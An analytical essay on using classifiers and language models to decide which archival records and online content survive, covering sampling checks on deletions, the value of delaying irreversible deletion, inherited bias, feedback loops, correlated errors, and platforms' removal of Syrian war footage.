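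The Cabinet Office calls its samples "statistically significant". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) calls "statistically significant sample" a non-sequitur and lists it among the signs of muddled statistics in vendors' publications. Whether a sample is large enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it. With about 140 valuable files, staff could estimate a recall near 90% to within five percentage points. If 3% of files are valuable, they would have to read about 4,600 to find 140, which would take one person five or six days at the Cabinet Office's pace. That seems a reasonable amount of work before destroying a million files.

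A quicker check is to read only files that the system proposes to delete. If staff read 600 of them at random and find none valuable, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the proposed deletions are valuable. In the example above, that could still mean losing up to nearly 4,800 valuable files, or 16% of everything worth keeping.

### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes the archive decides only once. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed why this is a mistake when one choice, such as developing wilderness, is permanent. A government that leaves a valley alone can still develop it later, but it cannot undo flooding it, however much it learns about what the valley was worth.

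Suppose an archive holds a series of emigration files. Keeping them for the next 20 years costs £10,000, and keeping them after that costs another £10,000. There is a 10% chance that family historians will want the files, which would make them worth £150,000. Otherwise they are worth nothing. If the archive must make a final decision today, it should destroy them, because keeping them costs £20,000 and the expected benefit is £15,000.

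If it can decide again in 20 years, when it will know whether anyone wants the files, it spends £10,000 now to keep them until then. Nine times out of ten, it then destroys them and spends nothing more. One time in ten, it spends another £10,000 and has files worth £150,000. On average it gains £4,000, so it should keep the files for now.

Being able to learn before deciding turns an expected loss of £5,000 into a gain of £4,000. Economists call the £9,000 difference quasi-option value, which Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes as the value of learning conditional on preservation. An archivist who cared only about averages would reach the same answer, so the result does not depend on a cautious temperament. In this example, the threshold for keeping a file falls from about 13% to about 7%, and files with a chance between the two are worth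 keeping for one more period but not forever.

Waiting has this value only if the archive can expect to learn something. If nobody will ever look at the files or improve the tools, a delay only adds cost. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that costs can be irreversible too. An archive never gets back what it spends on storage, and if thieves copy a claimant's file during the extra 20 years, nobody can make it private again.

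Delayed deletion puts the idea into practice, and its effect depends on how long the delay is and what happens during it. Automated Intelligence (2021) says its software can keep a copy of deleted data for a fixed period, accessible only to authorised staff. The Cabinet Office uses the same product but describes its deletions as final. A short delay helps catch accidents, such as a rule applied to the wrong drive, but it rarely saves a record whose value nobody has noticed. If each of the 3,000 wrongly deleted files has a 1% chance of being requested in a given year, a 30-day delay would save two or three of them and a ten-year delay would save fewer than 300.

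A second review at the end of the delay would save far more. If a better system caught 90% of the first system's mistakes, it would recover 2,700 records, although a system trained on the same past decisions might well repeat those mistakes. Keeping the 953,600 rejected files for ten years would cost about £430,000 at the supplier's storage figure, or about £160 for each record recovered. At a hundredth of a penny per file a year, it would cost about £1,000. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a collection the size of the Cabinet Office's, and it makes immediate deletion hard to justify as a way to save on storage.

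### Losing records by keeping them

Many records that someone decides to keep are later lost, contrary to what the case for waiting assumes. Disks fail, contractors switch off old servers, and the one person who knew a password retires. If a neglected shared drive lost 1% of its files a year, about 18% would be gone after 20 years, nearly twice the share that the system in the example destroys by mistake. Neglect would destroy a smaller share than the system only if the drive lost less than about 0.5% of its files a year.

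Departments tend to put off the decision. In early 2023, according to Civil Service World, the Cabinet Office had 4.9 million files awaiting a decision in what it called "holding pens". The National Archives advises departments not to store digital files for long once the files are ready for transfer, and encourages them to send records early. If an archive wants to wait, someone has to look after the files in the meantime.

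Physical decay is the most serious of these losses because it is as permanent as deletion. It is also the cheapest to prevent, at least for a collection of 4 terabytes, which staff can copy twice and check for damage automatically. A specialist can often still open a file in an obsolete format by running the old software on a modern machine. But the Cabinet Office, whose 11 million files came in 170 formats, removes obsolete formats, among others, at an early stage, which deletes files that a specialist might have been able to open.

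A file that nobody can find is no use to the official who needs it this year, and Canning links the heap to departments failing in their legal duty to publish historic records. Deletion does make valuable files easier to find. In the worked example, a reader opening files at random would have to open about 33 to find a valuable one before the clear-out, and fewer than two afterwards. But the archive could get the same improvement by excluding the 953,600 rejected files from ordinary searches and moving them to cheap storage, with a date for the second review. The archive would still have to satisfy data protection law, so files full of personal details would need an earlier date than the rest.

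## Whose judgement does a trained system repeat?

An archivist who takes over from a colleague can read the old decisions and disagree with them, but a classifier trained on those decisions can only reproduce their pattern. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research up to 2020, describes an experiment on two collections of email in which software learned to replicate experts' decisions about which messages had business value. Business value is the test that Jenkinson and the Grigg committee preferred, so an archive that adopted the system would be taking their side in a century-old argument, possibly without noticing.

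### Old decisions as examples

Suppose the city trains a classifier on how its archivists appraised welfare files between 1970 and 2000. Those archivists threw away most files containing letters in Vietnamese, because nobody on the staff could read them. Although they never wrote this down as a rule, the classifier would give Vietnamese words negative weights, because those words rarely appear in the files marked for preservation. It would then reject similar files in 2026, when any archivist could have the letters translated in seconds.

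Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, trace many of the ethical problems of machine learning to how people collect and label data, which they think developers neglect. They distinguish historical bias, where the data accurately reflect an unfair practice, from representational bias, where the data leave out part of the population. The city's labels have historical bias because they accurately record what the archivists did. Collecting more labels from the same archivists would only make the classifier better at repeating that bias.

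British archives sampled some collections on the Grigg committee's advice, and Kuppili Venkata and colleagues say the samples often contained a good deal of unintended bias. To avoid passing on such bias, they suggest giving recent decisions more weight, which one commercial product in their trial could do. This would weaken the influence of the 1950s, but it assumes that the recent decisions were better and that people made them without the system's help.

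The National Archives team tried the usual remedies for classes of record with too few examples, but showing the model more of the rare examples, or fewer of the common ones, made hardly any difference. The team also reports that clustering missed the rare classes altogether. This is a problem for level 4, where the system sets the criteria itself, because staff can't correct a category that the software never formed.

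A language model could now write artificial examples of a rare class, which the team did not think possible for documents at the time. The examples would reflect the model's training data, so if that data included very little about Vietnamese families dealing with a British welfare office, they might not look much like the real files.

### What a language model brings with it

A large language model can appraise records without any labels from the archive, so it doesn't directly inherit the archive's old decisions. But it has learned from text that other people chose. Jo and Gebru discuss GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained it on text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. OpenAI wanted an easy way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading, so it in effect let Reddit's users appraise the web.

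Researchers have since measured some effects of such choices. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) sampled answers from 27 language models on 155 topics, some general and some specific to one of 12 countries, and compared the claims in them. On the country-specific topics, the models reflected writing in English more than writing in the local language. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites a comparison of 27 models, apparently the same one, in which the models made a significantly narrower range of claims than basic web searches turned up. It also cites several studies showing that the opinions in models' answers are mostly those of a small, privileged group.

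Part of the narrowing happens in post-training, when developers adjust a model after its initial training so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. Peter and colleagues studied which subjects this step pushes out. They asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change, testing a version of each from before post-training and versions from after it. They also included some commercial models, collected 92,800 answers in total, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Post-training changed how often the models mentioned different solutions, and a model trained specially on climate questions helped preserve a broader range.

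These studies measured what models write in response to open questions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of which historical records a model would keep. The results apply to that choice only if a model rates importance partly by how familiar a subject is, which seems likely but needs testing. A model might rate a welfare file as important because it mentions a famous strike, but not one that mentions a tenants' association known only from a Vietnamese newsletter. A 2026 model may well read Vietnamese fluently and still make this mistake.

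The instruction adds another set of values. "Keep records of historical significance" and "keep records that could help someone trace a relative" would probably produce opposite decisions about a soldier's pension file. Peter and colleagues put their question in 64 wordings, because a model's answer can depend on small changes in phrasing. They also used vague words such as "best" to see how the models would interpret them. "Significance" is just as vague, and if the archivist does not define it, the model's training determines how it is interpreted.

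People can at least read an instruction, as they can the Cabinet Office's Lexicon. The archive could publish the instruction, and a former claimant could object to a particular sentence in it.

### Deletions that nobody can check

Archivists get feedback on their decisions only for the records they keep. Errors in the first system would matter less if experience corrected them, as it does for a weather forecaster who learns the next day whether it rained.

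Suppose a system sorts letters about damp housing and keeps 200 of every 1,000. Over the next few years, staff open some of the 200, find several that weren't worth the space, and mark those as mistakes. The other 800 no longer exist, so if 20 of them should have been kept, nobody finds out. When staff retrain the system, nearly all the corrections are therefore about letters it should have deleted, and the new version keeps fewer, perhaps 180. It also has fewer surviving letters about damp to learn from.

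Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. In a familiar example, a bank learns which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

A fall from 200 to 180 is 10%. If the same thing happened at every retraining, the archive would keep 162 letters in the next round, 118 after five rounds and 70 after ten, which is about 35% of the original number (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). No single step would look alarming. If each version drops letters but never adds any, the second version's decisions match the first's on 98% of the letters, and the decisions after ten rounds still match the first's on 87%.

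Sampling would not reveal the early steps either. If letters about damp make up 1% of the whole collection, a random sample of 1,000 records contains about ten of them. On average, the first version would keep two of the ten and the next would keep 1.8.

The 10% is invented, and no archive has published a real figure. It could be zero, or it could rise if staff were anxious about losing things and corrected the system accordingly. An archive can't find out if it never looks at what it rejects. The random sample of rejected records proposed earlier would help, provided archivists labelled it without first seeing the system's scores. They would then have examples of both kinds of error to train the next version on.

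### Narrowing over repeated use

Research on language models offers some evidence about what happens when a system learns from its own results. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. When given a passage about the building of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

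Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 concerns a particular subject, and each generation of a system is trained on 1,000 documents drawn at random from the previous generation's output. The chance that none of them concerns the subject is 37% (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If that happens, no later generation can recover the subject.

Critics replied that few developers would train a model only on its predecessor's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and others showed that the errors stay within a limit if each generation's text is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Shumailov's team had found that keeping 10% of the original text made the damage minor.

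The criticism is less reassuring for an archive, because deletion does remove the originals. However, a classifier produces labels rather than new documents, so only the labels can degrade, not the surviving records. An archive can guard against this with little effort by keeping the first set of labels that people made by hand, along with the documents, and including them every time it retrains the system.

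Peterson (2024) argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that language models tend to give answers from the middle of the range of what people think, and that easy access to these answers may discourage people from looking further. The Decoder repeats his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". That is a real explanation, but it leaves out the others.

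In one simulation, people choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and learning from a cheaper AI source that omits the extremes. The 100 most recent things they have learned make up public knowledge. When the AI source was 20% cheaper, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that the AI source omits the extremes, so the simulation can't show how common the problem is.

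Later work also suggests that collapse is avoidable. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related economic model and finds that collapse is unlikely if people keep making an effort for other reasons, such as professional norms or an institutional duty, both of which archivists have. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others in which people learn from an AI system that follows the population's average. Copying the system leaves them no better off overall, unless those who copy something that fails can reject it and learn for themselves. Historians can do this when a search gives poor results, but archivists can't do it for a deletion because they never see it fail.

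Peterson's argument applies best to archives where readers depend on a search engine. If historians stop requesting records that the software ranks low, those records will look unwanted in the request figures. An archive that appraises by expected use might then delete them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which people and a language model learn from each other. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and the alternatives shrink or vanish. In the paper's mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures some quantity, with random error, and consults an AI adviser that forms its view from everyone's beliefs. People treat its advice as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice, and the adviser then learns from their updated beliefs.

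Whether this does harm depends on three numbers: the number of people (*n*), the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief (*a*), and the weight each person gives to the adviser's (*b*), where a weight of 1 means as much as one's own belief. If *n* × *a* × *b* is no more than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the group grows more and more confident in a false answer, even though its members keep making honest measurements. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

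Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a language model and had them discuss four controversial topics, consulting an adviser that could see all their views. On every topic, the group converged near one extreme. They also looked for the effect in about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations with 167,000 users over a year. On questions of morality, politics and religion, the range of ideas in users' messages began to fall faster after each of three updates to the model.

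The real data are much less conclusive than the mathematics. Over the year, the range of ideas on those questions narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures suggested narrowing after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Users might have changed what they asked for when the model changed, without changing what they believed.

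Records offices could easily build the same loop by retraining a system on suggested labels that a records manager had accepted or corrected, as one commercial product in the National Archives trial allowed. If the manager accepts a doubtful suggestion because she assumes the software has detected something, the next version learns from her label as though she had chosen it on her own. Giving more weight to recent decisions would strengthen the loop. For a team of five records managers, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 0.2, as it would if each side gave the other about 45% as much weight as itself.

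The model assumes that there is a true value to find, which is doubtful for many appraisals. The people in the model also have an advantage over archivists, because they keep measuring the thing they disagree about, while nobody can re-examine a deleted file.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that if a writer asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself, software that detects AI-written text will not flag it, although the substance came from the model. Similarly, a label entered by a person may repeat the system's suggestion. To know which labels are independent, an archive has to record, for each one, whether the person saw the suggestion first.

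### Five archives, one system

The loss is worse if several archives use the same system. Suppose five archives are each offered a copy of a small local newsletter, and each has a 30% chance of keeping it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the newsletter survives about 83% of the time. If all five use the same system on identical copies, they all make the same decision, and the newsletter survives only 30% of the time.

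The shared system keeps either five copies of a newsletter or none. Out of 1,000 such newsletters, it would lose 700, compared with 168 for the independent archives. Both arrangements keep 1.5 copies per newsletter on average, so the extra losses don't save any space. The 700 would also tend to share a trait, such as language, whereas independent decisions would spread the losses more widely.

Even a little variety among the systems helps. If the five archives used two independent systems between them, the newsletter would survive 51% of the time, and with three it would survive 66%. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title about language models that learn from generated text.

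Most government records exist in only one place, so a second archive can't rescue them. For these, one archive could use two different systems and delete a file only if both reject it. In the earlier example of a million files, adding a second system that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently would reduce the wrongful deletions from 3,000 to 300. The archive would also keep about 19,000 more files needlessly. Storing them would cost some £850 a year even at the supplier's high price of 4.5 pence a file, which seems a very good price for saving 2,700 records.

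But buying from two companies does not guarantee independence. Peter and colleagues cite several studies that found that different companies' models produce increasingly similar outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and others, tested over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the archive's second system also rejected six in ten of the valuable files that the first wrongly rejected, the wrongful deletions would fall only to 1,800.

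Training five classifiers on separate parts of the same labelled collection would make them more varied, but each would have only a fifth of the examples. Combining different methods, such as a word list, a classifier trained on local decisions and a language model with a written instruction, is probably a better way to get different errors. An archivist who specialises in the subject may offer the most independent second opinion available, if she forms it before seeing the first.

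### Human archivists share biases too

The comparison so far is unfair to software because it assumes that human archivists decide independently. People can impose a single rule without a computer, as the Grigg committee did for every department in Britain. *RAG Collapse* makes the same point about writers, who produce similar articles when they all rely on Google's top results, although AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. If human archivists' shared habits made five archives behave like two independent ones, the newsletter would have survived about half the time even without an AI system.

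People's reasons are also hard to inspect. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues note that selection by people involves interpreting policies, and that it is not always possible to ask why someone chose a record. Staff can test a system much more directly. They could take 1,000 welfare files, change only the claimants' surnames from Smith to Nguyen, and count how many decisions change. An archivist given the same test would soon notice that the files were repeated. If the test showed bias, staff could correct the system and test it again that afternoon, and every archive using it could have the correction within a week, whereas British archivists took decades to change their minds about family history.

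This is a strong argument for using software that outsiders can test. But a supplier may not allow such tests, and somebody has to think of the right one. In 1960, few people would have thought to check whether a system undervalued papers about named individuals. Correcting a system also doesn't restore the records it has already deleted, and a shared system can delete the same kind of record in many archives before anyone finds the fault.

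Jo and Gebru recommend that developers, like archivists, record how and why they chose their data and have several people review those choices at different stages instead of leaving them to one engineer. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues agree, and want departments to publish how they assembled their training examples. Jo and Gebru also admit that archives are an imperfect model because they concentrate power in the archivists. A committee whose members share a background could review a training set carefully and still not notice that it has no letters in Vietnamese.

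Human inconsistency can save files that a rule would discard, and this is hard to reproduce in software. A clerk who disagreed with the Grigg committee's rule, or never got round to applying it, would have left such files behind. Software applies its rule to every file on the drive, so an archive that wants some rejected files to survive has to arrange it, either by keeping a random sample of them or by agreeing with neighbouring archives to use different systems.

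## What happens when companies' systems decide what survives online?

Jenkinson's officials and the staff of Te Papa knew they were choosing what to keep. Moderators at a video platform are deciding what viewers should be able to watch today, but if the platform holds the only copy of a video, their decision can also determine whether anyone sees it in fifty years.

The best-documented case is the war in Syria. Most foreign journalists and investigators couldn't get in, so people living through the war filmed it and posted the footage online, mainly on YouTube. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing in 2019 for three human rights and digital rights groups, noted that there were more hours of footage than hours of war, though the war had already lasted over 70,000 hours.

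Uploading to YouTube made sense for activists. Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, recalls them losing cameras and phones with masses of photographs on them, while YouTube offered free storage and a worldwide audience. But YouTube was never meant as an archive. According to Global Voices' *‘Envision a new war’* (2019), the big platforms were optimised for clicks and advertisements, not for verifying or cataloguing material.

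### How the footage disappeared

Before 2017, YouTube usually removed a video because a viewer had reported it and a moderator agreed that it broke the rules. In June 2017, YouTube introduced a classifier for violent extremism. It works on the same principle as the classifiers archives have tried, and picks out new videos for a moderator to check. According to YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, staff reviewed over a million videos to provide examples for the classifier. Within months, 83% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism came down before any viewer had reported them.

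The same video can be both propaganda and evidence. On 15 August 2017, two weeks after YouTube publicised its new system, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli. The warrant relied largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. An activist who saves such a video and a recruiter who spreads it upload the same images, so a classifier can only infer their purpose from the title, the account and other context.

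Platforms also use hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share a database of hashes of terrorist material, and by July 2020 it held more than 300,000. When someone uploads a file that matches, a platform can block it without anyone considering why that person posted it. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in September 2020, points out that cutting a video or adding context to it prevents a match. An unaltered copy, which is what a court would most want, is therefore the easiest to block. If one company mislabels a video, the others may block it too, just as archives that share one system would all reject the same material.

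Platforms multiplied the losses by penalizing whole accounts. Hadi al-Khatib, who co-founded the Syrian Archive to preserve footage of the war, told The New Arab that YouTube had shut about 180 Syria-related channels since June 2017. His group got about 20 of them back, which restored some 400,000 videos, or around 20,000 per channel. Most of those videos had presumably never broken a rule or come up for review. They disappeared because YouTube shut the channel they were in, just as a file in the National Archives' trial took its label from its folder.

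Human reviewers were supposed to catch the software's errors. Until March 2020, YouTube said it removed videos its software had flagged as extremist only after a person had reviewed them, so the mass removals of 2017 happened with that safeguard in place. The company suspended human review for some content when the pandemic emptied its offices. TRT World's *Activists accuse YouTube of destroying digital evidence of Syria war* quotes the company admitting that it was removing more material that might not break its rules as a result, and promising to quickly reinstate anything removed by mistake once it learned of the error.

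### The companies' reasons

In 2017, users were uploading over 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to the company's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*. Watching all of it once would have required 24,000 people watching at all times, or about 100,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. YouTube also said that its systems were in many cases more accurate than people at flagging videos for removal, though it gave no figures and conceded that the tools weren't perfect.

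Leaving material up can do serious harm. In March 2019, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his attack on two mosques, in which he killed 51 people. Facebook removed too little in Myanmar, where the military used it in 2017 to incite violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The company had too few moderators who read Burmese, and its software couldn't process the font that many people there used. Facebook later admitted that it had failed to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Companies also have a financial reason to remove such material. Fortune (2017) reports that advertisers boycotted YouTube that year after finding their advertisements beside extremist videos.

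The earlier calculation about deletion gives a very different answer when a platform does it. Suppose a company thinks that leaving up a recruitment video is 50 times as bad as removing an innocent one. It should then remove anything with more than about a 2% chance of being recruitment material, even though nearly all the videos just above that threshold will be innocent. An archivist with the same video would need to be almost certain that it was worthless before she deleted it. Both are being reasonable, because the company faces the consequences of the videos it leaves up, while much of the harm from removing videos falls on other people, such as an investigator who needs them ten years later.

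Human Rights Watch accepts that companies are right to take down material that could incite violence, but it objects that they keep no copy that investigators can use. This is a stronger criticism than saying the software makes mistakes, because it applies even to correct removals.

### What the counts show

Between 2007 and early 2020, Human Rights Watch publications linked to at least 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in support of allegations of abuse. When staff tried the links in April 2020, 619 of them, or 11%, no longer worked. The organisation couldn't tell how many of those items the platforms had removed, since users also delete their own posts or make them private, and some links showed only a notice that the video was unavailable.

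The Syrian Archive had a much larger collection and had saved its own copies. By June 2020 it had preserved 1,748,358 YouTube videos, of which 361,061 (21%) were no longer online. For its sister project on Yemen, the share was 14%.

The 21% figure is weaker evidence of removal by classifiers than it seems. Summers and Punzalan cite an estimate that about a quarter of all links on the web break every seven years, or roughly 4% a year. At that rate, about a fifth of links five or six years old would have broken even if no classifier had removed anything. YouTube videos should last longer than pages on small websites, but nobody has published a baseline for comparable videos. The timing is better evidence. Kayyali, who works for Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, describes Syrian videos disappearing at an extraordinary rate immediately after YouTube announced that it was using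 machine learning.

The 21% also excludes items that were taken down and later reinstated. By 2020, Mnemonic had helped to get 650,357 items reinstated, including footage of attacks on hospitals and of chemical weapons. If all of them were in the Syrian collection, as much as 58% of that collection had been offline at some point.

Facebook's published figures allow a rough check on its errors. In the first three months of 2020 it removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda". Users appealed in 180,100 cases and won 22,900 of them, or 13%. Facebook restored another 199,200 items without any appeal, so appeals found only about a tenth of the errors it corrected. Together the restorations equal about 3.5% of the quarter's removals. The true error rate is probably higher, because Facebook could correct only the mistakes somebody noticed, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

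Material that a company's software removes can stay offline because nobody is left to appeal. Al Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen journalist, filmed the war until the Islamic State murdered him for it when he was 21. Three years later, YouTube's software erased his page, and nobody could get it restored because he was dead.

### Copies held elsewhere

Luck played a large part in what survived. In July 2019, Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found an unusually clear video of an airstrike in northern Yemen. The strike had killed at least 55 civilians, according to Amnesty International. The video had been online for years, but it was gone the day after Waters sent the link to a colleague. YouTube did not give him a copy, and he learned only in 2020 that Mnemonic's Yemeni Archive had saved one.

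Rescue on this scale depends on very few people. In 2017, the Syrian Archive had a team of six and a budget of $96,000, part of it from Google, which owns YouTube. Mnemonic's archives have since grown to over 15 million items, according to Rights CoLab. But New Lines Magazine reports that such groups still rely on small teams and constantly struggle for money.

Archivists can also save only what they find before a platform removes it. Automated systems flagged 93% of the 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020, and about half of those came down before anyone had watched them. A European war crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that when people have watched a video, someone nearly always mentions it, so he can ask the company for it. If software blocks the upload, nobody sees the video and he doesn't learn that it exists.

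Companies sometimes keep the material they remove. YouTube once restored material two years after taking it down, and Facebook, which promises to keep removed posts for 90 days when the authorities ask, has kept some for far longer. In 2018, Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military but preserved them, and in August 2020 it gave data from them to United Nations investigators. Earlier that month, it had objected to a request for similar material from Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide. Facebook said American privacy law forbade the disclosure. By removing the Myanmar material and keeping a copy, Facebook did at least part of what Human Rights Watch wants. For most other removals, outsiders don't know whether a copy exists or when the company will erase it.

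Human Rights Watch proposed an independent body to hold removed material, modelled on the American system for handling images of child sexual abuse. Under that system, companies must take the images down, preserve them for a fixed period and send a copy to a designated centre. The comparison is imperfect because possessing such images is a crime almost everywhere, whatever the reason. Software therefore rarely needs to consider their context. Kayyali also warns against preserving everything. Footage that shows protesters' faces would be very useful to the government they were protesting against.

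### Rules and requests since 2020

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove an item after an official order. Earlier drafts would have required automated detection, but the final version doesn't. Platforms must keep what they remove for six months, for use in appeals and in investigating terrorist offences. That helps police who act quickly, but war crimes investigations often begin years after the events.

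When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) and other groups asked platforms to preserve possible evidence from Afghanistan. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the US Congress made a similar request. No independent body of the kind Human Rights Watch proposed is known to have opened since.

A more recent set of deletions would have happened even with a perfect classifier. In October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups, which together held more than 700 videos. The Intercept (2025) reports that YouTube confirmed it deleted them after a review, because the US government had sanctioned the groups over their work with the International Criminal Court.

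The other case concerns government requests. *186,000 Arabic Posts Flagged, Five in Hebrew* (2026) cites figures from Israel's justice ministry showing that prosecutors asked six platforms to remove over 186,000 items between May 2024 and September 2026, nearly all in Arabic. The platforms removed 137,059, about 74%. The ministry classed 99% of its requests as involving suspected terrorism offences and says it judges posts by their content, not by who posted them. It hasn't published the posts, so nobody outside the ministry can test that claim or count how many were journalism or eyewitness accounts.

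Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, summarises a study of 3,520 cases involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Users brought the cases to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, between 2021 and 2025. Only a third involved an identifiable breach of the rules, and Meta did not reply to nearly half of the group's 2,828 appeals. Because the cases came from people with a grievance, they are weak evidence about moderation as a whole, but unanswered appeals are a problem even if the cases were not typical. Meta has said that it is improving its Arabic moderation and its explanations to users.

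### Crawlers and closed doors

Some of the 700 deleted Palestinian videos survive in the Wayback Machine, the public collection of old web pages run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco. Its crawlers have followed links since 2003, saving what they can. National libraries collect more narrowly. The British Library, for example, collects the .uk domain, and other institutions send crawlers only to sites they have listed in advance, known as a seed list.

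Even the largest effort to archive the web captures only part of it. In 2015, the Internet Archive announced that it had saved 438 billion pages. Google had counted a trillion addresses seven years earlier. Summers and Punzalan warn against concluding that the Archive had 44% of the web, because the Archive counts every visit to the same address separately, and the web had kept growing since Google's count. A crawler also can't fill in a search form, so it misses most of what is in databases. And it saves one version of a page that may change many times a day or look different to every visitor who logs in.

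Site owners also help decide what survives. By convention, they list the crawlers they want to keep out in a text file called robots.txt. The Internet Archive used to apply these files even to pages it had already saved. If a domain expired and its new owner excluded crawlers, the Archive could stop showing the public decades of the previous owner's pages. In 2017 the Archive announced that it would rely less on robots.txt, though it still considers owners' requests to be left out.

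More websites have restricted archiving since AI companies began collecting text for training. In August 2025, Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive save little more than its home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in January 2026 that The New York Times was blocking the Archive's crawlers and that The Guardian had restricted its access. Publishers say the Wayback Machine lets AI companies use articles for free that they would otherwise have to license. The Archive replies that it is a library, that it takes steps to prevent bulk copying, and that the public will lose part of the historical record because of what AI companies do.

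Publishers have a real grievance, and most large newspapers keep their own archives. But to check whether a newspaper has quietly rewritten an article, a reader needs a copy held by someone else. Since 2013, British law has let the national libraries copy UK websites without permission, while generally restricting readers to computers on library premises. This is inconvenient for readers, but it preserves the page while protecting the publisher's sales.

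### Two encyclopedias

Leaving something out of an encyclopedia doesn't destroy any sources, but an encyclopedia does influence what people find and believe. In Assmann's terms, it belongs to the canon. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles that its language model, Grok, had written or adapted. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia.

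Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, of Cornell Tech in New York, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia within weeks of its launch. They found much of the text highly derivative of Wikipedia, although the articles were usually much longer. The sources differed more, as Grokipedia cited many more sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. This measure depends partly on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk would dispute, but the researchers got a similar result with ratings by outside scholars. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed most from their Wikipedia versions. These findings describe the site at its launch, and xAI can rewrite any article at any time.

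At first, readers who found an error could only report it. Later in 2025, xAI let them propose edits, which Grok accepts or rejects. This comes close to level 4, where the system sets the criteria itself, although xAI's staff determine and can change how Grok behaves.

Volunteers decide what stays on Wikipedia. Their main test, called notability, is whether independent and reliable sources have covered a subject in some depth. The rule keeps out advertisements and hoaxes, and it spares volunteers from judging who is important. But volunteers also inherit the judgements of whoever published those sources, and Booms's plan to rank events by published opinion has the same problem. In May 2018, a volunteer rejected a draft article on the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland, who won the Nobel Prize that October, because its sources didn't show that she was notable.

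The sociologist Francesca Tripodi found that between 2017 and 2020, women were the subjects of under 19% of the biographies on the English Wikipedia but over 25% of those nominated for deletion. A woman's biography was about 1.4 times as likely as a man's to be nominated. Some of the gap could exist because volunteers had recently added many articles on women, and new articles attract more scrutiny. Tripodi argues that it also partly reflects how editors judge women's achievements, because among people who met the criteria, women's biographies were more likely than men's to be nominated.

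She could do this study because Wikipedia's deletion debates are public. Anyone can read who proposed a deletion, what others replied and how it ended, and administrators can still see and restore most deleted articles. Grok might be more consistent than the volunteers, or less so, but testing this would require a full record of the edits it refused and the reasons it gave.

### A record of what went

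YouTube has shown that a platform can limit harm without deleting anything. In 2017, it began to put some offensive but permitted videos behind a warning, and stopped recommending them or allowing comments. It said this preserved "a historical record of content in the public interest". A researcher with the address can still watch such a video, so demotion is much better than deletion wherever the law allows it. But demotion is harder to detect. Users will notice if their video disappears, and may get a message about it, but they can only suspect something if its audience falls to a tenth of what it was. Reduced reach was among the restrictions people reported to 7amleh.

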